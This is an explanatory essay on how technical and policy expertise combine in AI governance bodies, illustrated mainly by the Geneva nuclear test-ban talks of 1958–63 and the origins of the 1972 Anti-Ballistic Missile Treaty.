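# What mix of technical and policy expertise makes AI governance effective

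## What counts as expertise, and what counts as effective

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence: laws, technical standards, tests of models, and agreements between companies or states. Several governments have set up specialist bodies to do part of this work. A government setting up a new one with 100 funded posts would have to decide how many go to machine-learning researchers, how many go to lawyers, diplomats, security officials or biologists, and who leads them.

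Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had around 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90, or a little over a third, were technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That share was one government's choice, and it is weak evidence of what works best because nobody has run the same institute with a different one. It is easier to argue for having some technical staff. *Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical talent in AI governance, lists policy tasks that call for more of it, from working out what AI systems can do to tracking the changes that developers make after release. However, this does not show that a body with more technical staff governs better.

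The meaning of "AI expert" depends on who uses the term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists who had at least two years of professional work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications. Most had both. Among those who named an employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). These criteria are sensible for a survey of opinion, but a hiring manager could not use them to identify who can test a model or persuade a hostile delegation to accept a clause.

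### Kinds of expertise

*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), classifies expertise by what a person can do with it rather than by certificates. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Examples of people who have it are a seismologist who runs a network of ground sensors and decides from the traces whether an event was an earthquake or an underground explosion, and an engineer who trains a machine-learning model.

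Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do their work. After enough years around seismologists, a diplomat might be able to follow an argument about why small explosions disappear into background noise, and to notice an evasive answer. A lawyer might learn enough about machine learning to discuss with engineers why a model scores higher when testers give it better tools, without being able to run the test. American Scientist's review of the pair's later book gives Collins himself as the prototype: after long research among physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, he could pass as an expert in conversation but could not do the experiments or the mathematics.

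Collins and Evans's main example of how the two kinds of expertise combine comes from sheep farming. After the Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The local farmers knew a great deal about the sheep and about how rainwater behaved on the hills. Government scientists needed that knowledge but were reluctant to accept it from them. Collins and Evans conclude that two groups can pool their contributory expertise as long as one has interactional expertise in the other's field, and that this group is then responsible for the pooling. If neither group has it, Collins and Evans recommend a go-between who does.

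If this is true, the machine-learning researchers in the 100 posts need not learn treaty law, as long as enough of the lawyers can talk to them, or the other way round. But Collins and Evans base the claim on a few cases that other people had studied, and they do not test it.

Managers of large scientific projects seldom have contributory expertise in every field they coordinate, and one physicist complained that a project manager still did not understand the basic detection method after two years. Collins and Evans think managers need experience of original work in some related science, which they call referred expertise. They expect managers with this experience to do better and to command more authority, though again they offer no measurements. They group scientists who speak outside their specialism with the general public. By that standard, a celebrated machine-learning researcher has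 no special claim to be heard on inspection rights or the biology of pathogens.

Policy expertise is working knowledge of law, negotiation, administration and politics. People who have it know what parties will agree to, what a government can enforce and what it will fund. Page (2010), in *Bureaucrats and expertise*, shows that it includes several kinds of knowledge. He studied how officials wrote 52 regulations in France, Germany, Sweden, Britain, the United States and the European Union, using interviews with 96 of them. Some officials knew the past and present policies in a field and how they had worked. Some knew the process, like the German environment official who understood the differing views of the regional ministries in the negotiations. Government lawyers knew how to write a rule that would survive a challenge in court.

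Page uses "policy expertise" only for knowledge of the policies themselves. The wider sense, which includes knowledge of how decisions are made, suits international agreements better, because a delegation that knows its subject thoroughly can still fail if none of its members knows how the other side reaches a decision. Policy expertise also has contributory and interactional forms. For example, an engineer may learn to discuss the drafting of a treaty clause without being able to draft one.

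### Verification and epistemic communities

The need for both technical and policy expertise is clearest in verification, which means collecting and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. Collecting the evidence is largely technical work, while judging it also takes policy expertise. No monitoring system catches everything, so governments look for adequate verification, which is good enough to reveal any significant violation in time to respond. A seismologist can estimate the smallest explosion a network will detect, but military planners and politicians have to decide whether a smaller one would matter, and their answer may change from one year to the next.

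Experts sometimes do more than answer such questions when a government asks. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in world politics, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) described the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things, illustrated below with an imagined network that wants to end nuclear testing.

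1. Values that give them a reason to act, such as a wish to make nuclear war less likely.
2. Beliefs about causes, such as the belief that a halt to testing would slow the design of new warheads.
3. Standards of validity, such as agreement on which seismic records count as evidence of an explosion.
4. A common policy enterprise, here a test ban that each side can check.

Haas traces such a network's influence to uncertainty. Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are, and a crisis or shock often pushes them to ask for advice. The experts' interpretation then shapes the state's goals and how it pursues them. If members of the network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views can stay influential after the crisis has passed. Haas counts nuclear arms control, the subject of Emanuel Adler's article in the same issue, among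 the cases in which experts framed the problem before negotiators took it up.

Haas acknowledges that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far they follow such a network, and that politics tends to settle the matter where the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions.

That last condition is a worry for AI. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that the AI safety community is an epistemic community, with close networks, shared jargon and a large influence on policy for its size. It also found a risk of monoculture. Other AI researchers do not necessarily accept that community's view of the dangers, and the wider field seems to lack an agreed standard of validity. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) that no single body is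 in a position to form an expert consensus on AI. In the comments on American AI policy that they examined, the cited research divided almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which researchers post without formal review. A new body that hired all its technical staff from one school of thought would probably have a coherent team that rival experts could easily dismiss.

### Why competent people go unheard

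An expert can know the answer and still not be believed. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how scientific advice reaches decision-makers. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, they argue that the audience must see the advice as credible, relevant (which they call "salient") and legitimate. Advice is credible if the audience believes it is technically sound, relevant if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time, and legitimate if they regard the process behind it as fair and attentive to their interests. For example, a state might accept that a sensor works but reject its readings as illegitimate because only a rival's technicians handle them.

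Cash and colleagues argue that falling short on any one of these can make advice ineffective. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, went mostly unread by the treaty members it was meant for because they had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective.

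Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. Involving officials makes the work more relevant, since experts working alone may answer questions that officials don't need answered, but it can also make the work look political and so less credible. Similarly, an AI body that borrows engineers from a developer gains technical credibility but loses some legitimacy with everyone who distrusts that developer.

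The evidence behind this scheme is fairly broad. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of warnings in volcanic crises, counts more than 30 case studies. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the journal article that followed the working paper, concludes that systems work better when they raise all three qualities together, and that this takes deliberate communication, translation and mediation. But the working paper's cases concern water, crops, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. Rival military powers have stronger reasons to suspect each other than farmers and forecasters do, so legitimacy probably matters more in arms control than in those cases.

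People who cannot judge the science look instead at who took part, which organisation produced the result and whether that organisation has been right before. Similarly, where experts influenced the regulations Page studied, he attributes that influence more to their status than to what they knew. He studied only a few cases, did not choose them at random and left out interest groups. Still, his finding is a reason not to assume that the best-informed person in a meeting will prevail.

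Experts can also choose how to present themselves. Tran and colleagues use an older distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the options towards a policy they favour, and honest brokers, who use it to widen the options. They examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, civil society groups and others sent to American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. These comments therefore give little support to the worry that industry swamps regulators with technical material. However, the study counts citations, so it would miss cases where a company persuades an official in a meeting without citing anything.

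### Three tests and nine cases

An expert team can be competent and believed and still achieve nothing, so effectiveness has to be measured separately. We can judge it by whether the team's work produced an agreement or a working body, whether that agreement or body could do its technical job, such as detecting a forbidden explosion or finding a dangerous capability in a model, and whether it lasted.

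A case can pass one test of effectiveness and fail another. The Biological Weapons Convention exists but has no verification regime. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with older arms control, contrasts the convention with the chemical weapons regime, under which facilities are inspected. Survival is the weakest sign of merit, because a body may last by doing nothing that anyone minds. It is also of little use for judging AI bodies, since the oldest one considered here dates only from 2023.

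The evidence comes from nine cases. Six are from arms control: the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the seismologists' later work on a test ban, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, the inspections in Iraq, and the Iran nuclear deal. The other three are the British and American AI testing institutes, the EU AI Office, and the international science panels on AI together with research on verifying AI agreements. The cases were chosen to vary the mix of scientists, diplomats, lawyers and officials. They include failures because successes alone could not show whether failed efforts had the same mix.

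Nine cases make a very small sample, and they are not independent, since the United States takes part in most of them and seismologists matter in more than one. The cases also differ in the balance of power, the level of trust and the technology, any of which might explain an outcome better than staffing does. Published research does not make up for these limits. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most work on the subject consists of single case studies of scientists, which largely leaves out lawyers, diplomats and soldiers.

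Haas's contributors partly addressed this problem by comparing what policymakers believed before and after experts became active, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. If a government changed its position soon after hearing a particular argument, while a similar government that never heard the argument kept its position, expertise becomes a more plausible cause. This evidence is much weaker than an experiment, and it cannot show the ideal percentage of engineers.

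### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Most of the arms-control cases concern nuclear weapons, and many people doubt that nuclear history offers many lessons for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. She accepts the main differences between the technologies but argues that comparing them is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, warns about what fails, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. Several of the works caution that history offers no counterfactuals and that the early nuclear age happened only once. For staffing, the comparison seems most useful for understanding how experts win trust and least useful for deciding which experts to hire.

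The first reason for that weakness is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this contrast from Kissinger and Allison. Cold War governments often employed their own weapons experts. An AI regulator must recruit many of its experts from the firms it oversees, or rely on what those firms choose to disclose. Nuclear cases therefore understate how hard it is for AI regulators to hire experts and the conflicts of interest that come with hiring them.

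Software is also hard to see and easy to copy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and large facilities, while a model spreads easily once someone releases its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The physical side of AI is easier to inspect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates large-scale computing as partly observable, and one work in Hatz's review, by Baker, argues that verification could be manageable if it focused on chips. Another, by Sastry and colleagues, cautions that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium, and that released weights have no nuclear parallel. An AI inspectorate would presumably need people who know chips and data centres, and the nuclear cases cannot show it how to choose them.

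Negotiations take years, and the technology may have moved on before they finish. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* suggests that treaties may be too slow. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* expresses doubt that the time for AI arms control has come, and discusses confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Experts can fall behind too. A researcher who leaves a laboratory for a ministry stops training models, and within a few years may be able to discuss the newest ones but not build or test them, unless the ministry provides the computing power and access to keep doing so.

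## The Geneva test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), which draws partly on interviews with participants, calls this the first time a group of scientists had an independent negotiating task.

The meeting grew out of a long deadlock. From 1946 the American government wanted a working system of control before any political agreement on nuclear weapons, while the Soviet government wanted to ban the weapons first. In 1957 diplomats from both countries proposed a halt to testing as a smaller first step, but they could not agree on how to begin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, objected that technical talks would only cause delay and that experts could not solve political problems. President Eisenhower refused to open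 political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. In an April 1958 letter, he argued that a treaty could then start operating soon after ratification. Khrushchev agreed to technical talks a month later (Barth, 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*).

### Scientists without instructions

Eisenhower acted on the advice of his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, and the government did little to explore where the proposal might lead. When the physicist Hans Bethe presented a scientific panel's findings on a test ban to the National Security Council that April, the council spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and about five on detection. In June Dulles told reporters that the experts would have complete authority to treat detection as a purely technical matter, and that he did not "anticipate that there will be any need for political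 guidance."

Adequate verification required a political decision about how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate, given what a rival could learn from small secret tests. Jacobson and Stein report that several scientists urged the administration to choose a figure. The administration never did, and the delegation left for Geneva without one.

Officials chose the three American members of the delegation partly for their opinions. Ernest Lawrence, who directed a weapons laboratory, opposed a test ban. Robert Bacher, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), moderately supported one. The chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, counted as neutral. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, but met so much resistance that he recommended Lawrence instead. This balance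 suggests officials expected personal views to affect the delegation's conclusions, which is hard to reconcile with Dulles's description of the job.

All three were physicists. They had seismologists among their advisers, but Bethe's panel had included none, and the President's Science Advisory Committee had none until 1962. The State Department sent three fairly junior officers, and the one in charge of disarmament affairs was 33 years old.

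The Soviet delegation was more mixed. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led it, and its members included a Nobel laureate, a seismologist and Semyon Tsarapkin, a leading Soviet diplomat. Tsarapkin did not speak in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he played a crucial part in deciding the Eastern position.

### An agreement that rested on one test

The Conference of Experts held 30 sessions between 1 July and 21 August. The scientists compared ways to detect an explosion, including sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves, which travel through the ground. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because they may release no debris at the surface and their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes.

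The best clue to whether a tremor came from an explosion or an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record a push first. An earthquake usually produces a pull at some stations. A seismologist who sees a clear pull can therefore rule out an explosion, but in a weak signal the first motion may disappear into background noise.

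The experts had data from only one deep underground nuclear test, Rainier, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) in Nevada in September 1957. Its signal barely stood out from the noise on the record from Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles away. Investigators who knew exactly where the explosion had taken place still needed more than two months to find radioactive material from it. The experts apparently considered this one test enough to recommend a detection system for underground tests, but they declined to recommend one for tests at very high altitude, where neither side offered any data.

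The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Western scientists estimated that these would identify only 5 per cent of 1-kiloton underground explosions and half of 5-kiloton ones. Two Americans calculated that a 90 per cent chance of identifying a 1-kiloton explosion would take about 650 posts, a number Fedorov made clear his government would not accept. William Penney of Britain then proposed a compromise of about 170 land posts and several ships. This network could recognise about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those equivalent to 1 kiloton.

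The choice between these designs determined how large an explosion a state could hide. Fisk tried hard to learn from Washington whether Penney's network would be an acceptable risk, but he got no answer. He also suggested a report listing the strengths and limits of all three designs, but Fedorov would agree only to a report with one design. On 11 August the two sides settled on a network much like Penney's. They expected that each year it would leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes indistinguishable from explosions of about 5 kilotons, so they also accepted on-site inspection, in which a team visits the site of a suspicious event.

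Evidence changed some minds in Geneva. Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet scientists first claimed that sound waves would reveal explosions at very long range. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical range was much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their draft with small changes. After weeks of delay, it also accepted that aircraft carrying foreign observers might sometimes collect air samples over Soviet territory.

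Many members of the American delegation had arrived suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville reports that every Western representative he discussed this with gave up that suspicion. One reason he gives is that the Soviet scientists kept pressing for a network sensitive to 1 kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would have had little reason to request. Scoville took part in the conference he was judging, but his argument does not depend on trusting anyone's sincerity.

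Eisenhower welcomed the report and offered to use it as the basis for negotiating a suspension of tests. The political scientist Robert Gilpin later criticised the American scientists for "regrettable errors", which he attributed to a lack of political guidance. Jacobson and Stein think the scientists' technical work was probably as good as existing knowledge allowed. They object instead that scientists with very thin instructions had fixed both the detection threshold and the control system on which the United States would negotiate. A negotiator can normally trade more control posts for fewer inspections, or the reverse, but the single recommended design made that much harder. However, they also think that a divided American government might never have entered negotiations without the report.

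### New data and the breakdown of 1959

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. Meanwhile, American seismologists were analysing a new series of underground tests, which led them to lower their estimate of Rainier's magnitude, the standard measure of the strength of a seismic event, from 4.25 to 4.06. They also found that the first motion was harder to read than the 1958 experts had assumed.

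The change in magnitude was less than half the margin of error of about 0.4, and the scientists who first presented the results in Geneva did not think them very significant. But weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. By January 1959 the official American estimate of how many earthquakes a year could pass for explosions of 5 kilotons or more had risen at least tenfold, from between 20 and 100 to between 200 and 1,000.

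The American delegation gave the new data to the conference without proposing how to repair the network. Several State Department officials had concluded that the Washington agencies would never agree on a reasonable proposal, and the United States still had no threshold policy to revise. Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, replied that political talks needed a fixed basis and that new information could always turn up. Dulles had some sympathy with this argument. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*, from early 1959, he told advisers that abandoning a report the United States had itself sought would put the country "in a very bad posture". One adviser, Robert Lovett, answered that the technical basis of the American position appeared to be undermined.

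After months of refusal, the Soviet government agreed to another meeting of experts, Technical Working Group 2, which met in November and December 1959. Fisk and Fedorov again led the two main delegations. The American terms of reference required the scientists to reassess the 1958 network in light of the new data. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and would not reopen its conclusions.

#### The seismograph

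The Americans had recorded their tests with the Benioff seismograph. Soviet scientists objected that the new readings were irrelevant to the network because the 1958 report had specified a somewhat different instrument. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, including the Soviet ones, met the specification exactly.

In the second week the delegations discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report did not match. Each side had thought the specification described the kind of instrument it already used. The only American at the 1958 conference who spoke fluent Russian had left before the drafters prepared the final texts.

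The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet interpretation of the specification and installed it in Oklahoma beside one like those they had used in the tests. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the one built to the Soviet interpretation was considerably worse at showing the first motion. The Soviet scientists still rejected the American data.

#### The data points and the two formulas

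The delegations also disagreed about which readings to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two stations in southern California that gave unusually low magnitudes, as well as every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered the readings unreliable. For the Blanca test, the American average magnitude was 4.8 and the Soviet average 5.1. The American seismologist Carl Romney said there was no seismological reason for the exclusions, and the mathematician John Tukey said almost any statistician would find the procedure very peculiar.

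The two sides then fitted different formulas to the results. In both, *M* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10.

- United States: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet Union: *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

Suppose a station records a signal of magnitude 4.2. On the American formula, log *Y* is 4.2 − 3.65 = 0.55, so the yield was about 3.5 kilotons. On the Soviet formula, log *Y* is zero, so the yield was 1 kiloton. If a network could identify explosions only down to magnitude 4.2, the largest explosion a cheating state could hide would be more than three times as powerful under the American formula as under the Soviet one.

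| Yield | Magnitude, US formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons. They differ most for small explosions, which were the ones that worried the negotiators.

The choice of formula also affected how many earthquakes the network would have to distinguish from explosions. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, while the Soviet scientists put it at 7,400 and later 3,000. Neither side's estimates deserved much confidence. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He thought the uncertainty in extending those counts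 to the whole world was considerably larger than the change in the estimate caused by the new test data.

#### Decoupling

The Americans worried more about decoupling, muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back instead of cracking or being crushed, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out the theory after Teller asked colleagues to look for ways to evade the 1958 network.

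The theory implied that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would then look like a 1-kiloton explosion. Nobody had yet tested this with a nuclear weapon, and the group did not discuss whether a state could dig a large enough cavity in secret.

Bethe had told the 1958 conference that decoupling would not work. He now had to tell the Soviet scientists that his calculations had been wrong, and he presented the theory jointly with Latter, who opposed a test ban while Bethe supported one. Bethe later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the presentation implied that the Soviet Union might cheat on a massive scale.

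Fedorov at first refused to discuss the subject. One of his colleagues then argued that a cavity would barely change the signal, and another argued that a cavity might even strengthen it. Historians disagree about how the argument ended. Barth writes that the Soviet side dismissed the theory as speculation, whereas Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet scientists eventually admitted it was valid in principle but said there was no proof it would work in practice.

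### Bad faith or honest disagreement

The working group ended on 18 December without a common view of the network. It agreed on some improvements to instruments and techniques, and each delegation attached its own statement on everything else. Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity in front of the diplomats, and several American scientists feared that the quarrel had damaged friendships built over years.

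Barth finds that each scientist's position matched his nationality, which is striking for the Americans because they disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. The small British delegation complicates the pattern slightly, since it agreed with most of the American conclusions but not with those on magnitude and the number of earthquakes. Even this disagreement may have had a political cause, because the British government was keener on a treaty than the American one.

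Gilpin, writing in 1962, blamed Soviet bad faith. He thought the Soviet scientists tried to discredit the new data with specious arguments and, when that failed, resorted to contrived technicalities. The Oklahoma experiment is probably the best evidence for this, because the Soviet scientists saw a direct comparison of the instruments and did not change their position.

Barth read the verbatim records and found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. He thinks the science was uncertain enough to allow both sides' readings. Seismologists then used three magnitude scales that differed slightly, so a competent person could defend more than one magnitude for the same explosion. He also found that the American scientists had no instructions to stress disagreement and were genuinely worried about the limits of detection.

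The transcripts support Barth on what the delegates said, but they are weak evidence of what the Soviet scientists privately believed, since a delegate under orders would be unlikely to have mentioned them in a recorded session. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that they had instructions not to agree to anything that made the 1958 network look less effective. The scientists could still have been sincere, since a government can send scientists whose honest views suit it. Gilpin himself thought the Soviet scientists were "no more political" than the Americans.

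The task itself probably mattered more than anyone's sincerity. Earlier in 1959, Technical Working Group 1 had considered how to detect tests at high altitude and in outer space. The governments broadly agreed on that narrower subject, and the scientists produced a joint report listing alternative systems. The second group had to settle a dispute in which every number affected how many foreigners would enter the Soviet Union. Many of the American scientists came to agree with the Soviet government that the number of on-site inspections was essentially a political question.

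Better communication might have prevented some of the trouble, such as the mismatch between the Russian and English texts. Jacobson and Stein argue that the politicians and diplomats also needed more scientific literacy. A diplomat able to discuss seismology with the experts might have asked in 1958 how much confidence anyone could place in a single test. But the delegates of 1959 understood one another's arguments and still did not find a threshold that both governments would accept.

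### The Surprise Attack Conference

A second set of talks in Geneva failed much faster. The Surprise Attack Conference opened on 10 November 1958, with five Western and five Eastern countries discussing how inspection could reduce the risk of surprise attack. William Foster led an American team that included prominent scientists and military officers. Its instructions limited it to technical and military questions, and Foster called the meeting a conference of technical experts.

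The Soviet government sent a deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, with another civilian and three generals. TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) gave the official Soviet position that discussing surprise attack was useless without steps towards disarmament. Kuznetsov called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and the closure of foreign bases, while Foster kept to the technical side. The delegations never agreed on an agenda. On 18 December they adjourned without setting a date to resume, and the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* quoted Kuznetsov's complaint that the West had turned the talks "into a means of preparing a surprise attack".

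According to the State Department memorandum, Foster told Dulles afterwards that the participants he had consulted thought resuming the talks on the same narrow basis would be useless. He still thought the talks were worthwhile because they revealed how much the Soviet Union valued secrecy as a military asset, and he recommended a wider discussion that would include limits on weapons.

The mismatch between the two teams cannot fully explain the failure. The Conference of Experts had also brought together a technical Western team and an Eastern one that included a senior diplomat. It opened with a similar quarrel, because the Soviet side wanted a promise in advance that success would lead to a test ban. The Soviet delegates gave way there after a few days, apparently because they wanted an agreed report on testing enough to accept a technical agenda. They had no comparable reason to do so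 on surprise attack, where inspection would have exposed their missile bases. A Western team with more diplomats might have recognised this sooner, but it is less clear that it could have changed the result.

### The treaty of 1963

For three years after the second working group, diplomats tried to negotiate around the technical dispute. The Soviet Union ended an informal pause in testing in August 1961, and the United States followed. By early 1963 the main disagreement was about the number of on-site inspections each year. The Soviet government offered three. In an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive, James Goodby, who worked on the negotiations, recalled that American officials wanted about seven or eight and doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three. They hoped that broad powers for inspectors would let them accept fewer visits, but the Soviet negotiators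 refused to discuss those powers.

In the summer of 1962 Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had already drafted most of a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The Western powers proposed it that August as an alternative to a complete ban, and the Soviet Union rejected both. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept the limited version. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, began talks in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

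The diplomats succeeded partly by avoiding the technical dispute. The treaty needed no control posts or foreign inspectors because the parties would rely on their own satellites, sensors and other remote instruments, known as national technical means. Nobody had to choose between the two formulas or decide how many earthquakes might be explosions.

However, Senator Albert Gore had proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban as early as November 1958, before the new seismic data reached the negotiators. The politics had to change before this proposal could produce a treaty. Jacobson and Stein attribute the delay largely to divisions within the American government, where each agency could block a clear decision, and they think the treaty might never have happened without President Kennedy's leadership. Barth stresses the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which pushed both sides towards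 an agreement. Goodby gives much of the credit to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. Kennedy admired Macmillan, and Goodby passed his own ideas through him.

The diplomats also relied on scientists. They knew which tests to leave out of the treaty because years of technical work had shown which ones a state could detect from outside. Kennedy and his chief negotiator in Geneva both worked harder to learn the technical details than their predecessors had. In 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, went to Geneva with other scientists to informally brief delegates from neutral countries. Soon afterwards the Swedish delegate said he saw no real difference between Swedish and American views on detecting tests. Scientists also accompanied Harriman to Moscow, this time to advise a negotiator who knew what his government would accept.

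The treaty succeeded as an agreement that the parties could verify, but it was a poor substitute for a complete ban because both countries went on testing underground. Seismologists and later negotiators still had to settle how small an underground explosion they could reliably identify.

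## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down nuclear warheads before they reach their targets. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all but very small ABM systems, in a treaty that lasted 30 years. The treaty is a leading case for the claim that experts can change what rival governments want, because scientists first had to persuade officials that defending their own cities might be dangerous.

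### Why a defence could feed an arms race

The argument starts from deterrence, in which each country refrains from attacking because it expects the other to have enough warheads left for a devastating reply. Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack by country B would destroy 800 of them. A's planners believe that 200 warheads landing on B would be just enough to deter it.

B now builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. Only 100 of A's 200 surviving warheads would get through. To land 200 again, A needs 300 to survive. If B's attack would still destroy four-fifths of A's force, A needs 1,500 warheads in all, so B's 100 interceptors have led A to build 500 more warheads. B's planners see that A's force has grown by half, worry about their own ability to retaliate, and order more weapons.

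B's interceptors would hardly help if A attacked first, because 900 of A's 1,000 warheads would still arrive. They would help much more if B attacked first and A retaliated with only its surviving warheads. A might therefore see the interceptors as preparation for a first strike, and in a crisis it might launch early to avoid losing its missiles.

Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *Advice and Dissent* that in the 1960s the Pentagon began a major programme to put several warheads on each missile so that it could overwhelm any Soviet defence. American officials also worried about a second, larger Soviet system, which turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

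The argument had critics from the start. Most American officers found it odd because the same logic implied that the United States should not aim at Soviet missiles either. Some scholars doubt that anyone can classify weapons as stabilising or destabilising. The example above also assumes that A's planners want a fixed number of warheads and will pay whatever it costs to maintain that number.

### How the idea reached both governments

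In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Adler (1992) credits the argument to an American epistemic community, the kind of expert network Haas described. It brought together physicists, many from the wartime radar and atomic bomb laboratories, and civilian strategists, many of them economists or mathematicians at the RAND Corporation. The physicists knew what radars and interceptors could do. Strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling had worked out how the threat of retaliation could keep two enemies from attacking each other.

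Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, came to arms control by working on how to defend against nuclear attack. As staff director of a government study of the problem in 1957, he concluded that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, and the book version quickly sold out its printing of 20,000 copies. When Kennedy took office, several members of the arms control network moved into the White House, the Pentagon and the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

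The network consisted of several factions united mainly by their opposition to common rivals. Cross argues that such a community's internal dynamics help determine its influence. Adler's case suggests that a community can have a lot of influence without agreeing on everything, as long as its members want the same policy.

The Soviet government at first saw nothing wrong with missile defence. American scientists tried to change this view through unofficial dialogues, in which experts from rival states talked without formally representing their governments. The best known were the Pugwash conferences, which had brought scientists from both blocs together since 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group, led on the American side by the Harvard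 biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965.

Unlike the scientists at Geneva in 1958, these participants were not drafting anything that would bind their governments, so a Soviet physicist could presumably take an argument home and consider it without conceding a negotiating position. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, dates the shift in Soviet opinion to about the end of 1967 and believes that private discussions had "greatly aided" it. He was not a neutral judge of their value, because he had run one of them.

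### The advice that lost in 1967

By then the scientists had lost the argument in Washington, after persuading presidents for a decade to delay deploying an ABM system. Eisenhower refused to deploy one because his advisers thought the technology inadequate. Kennedy criticised that refusal during his election campaign, but his own advisers soon convinced him that Eisenhower had been right.

In January 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, made a last attempt to persuade President Johnson not to deploy a nationwide defence against a Soviet missile attack. He brought every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defence research to the White House. Doty reports that they all said such a defence would not work and was not worth deploying.

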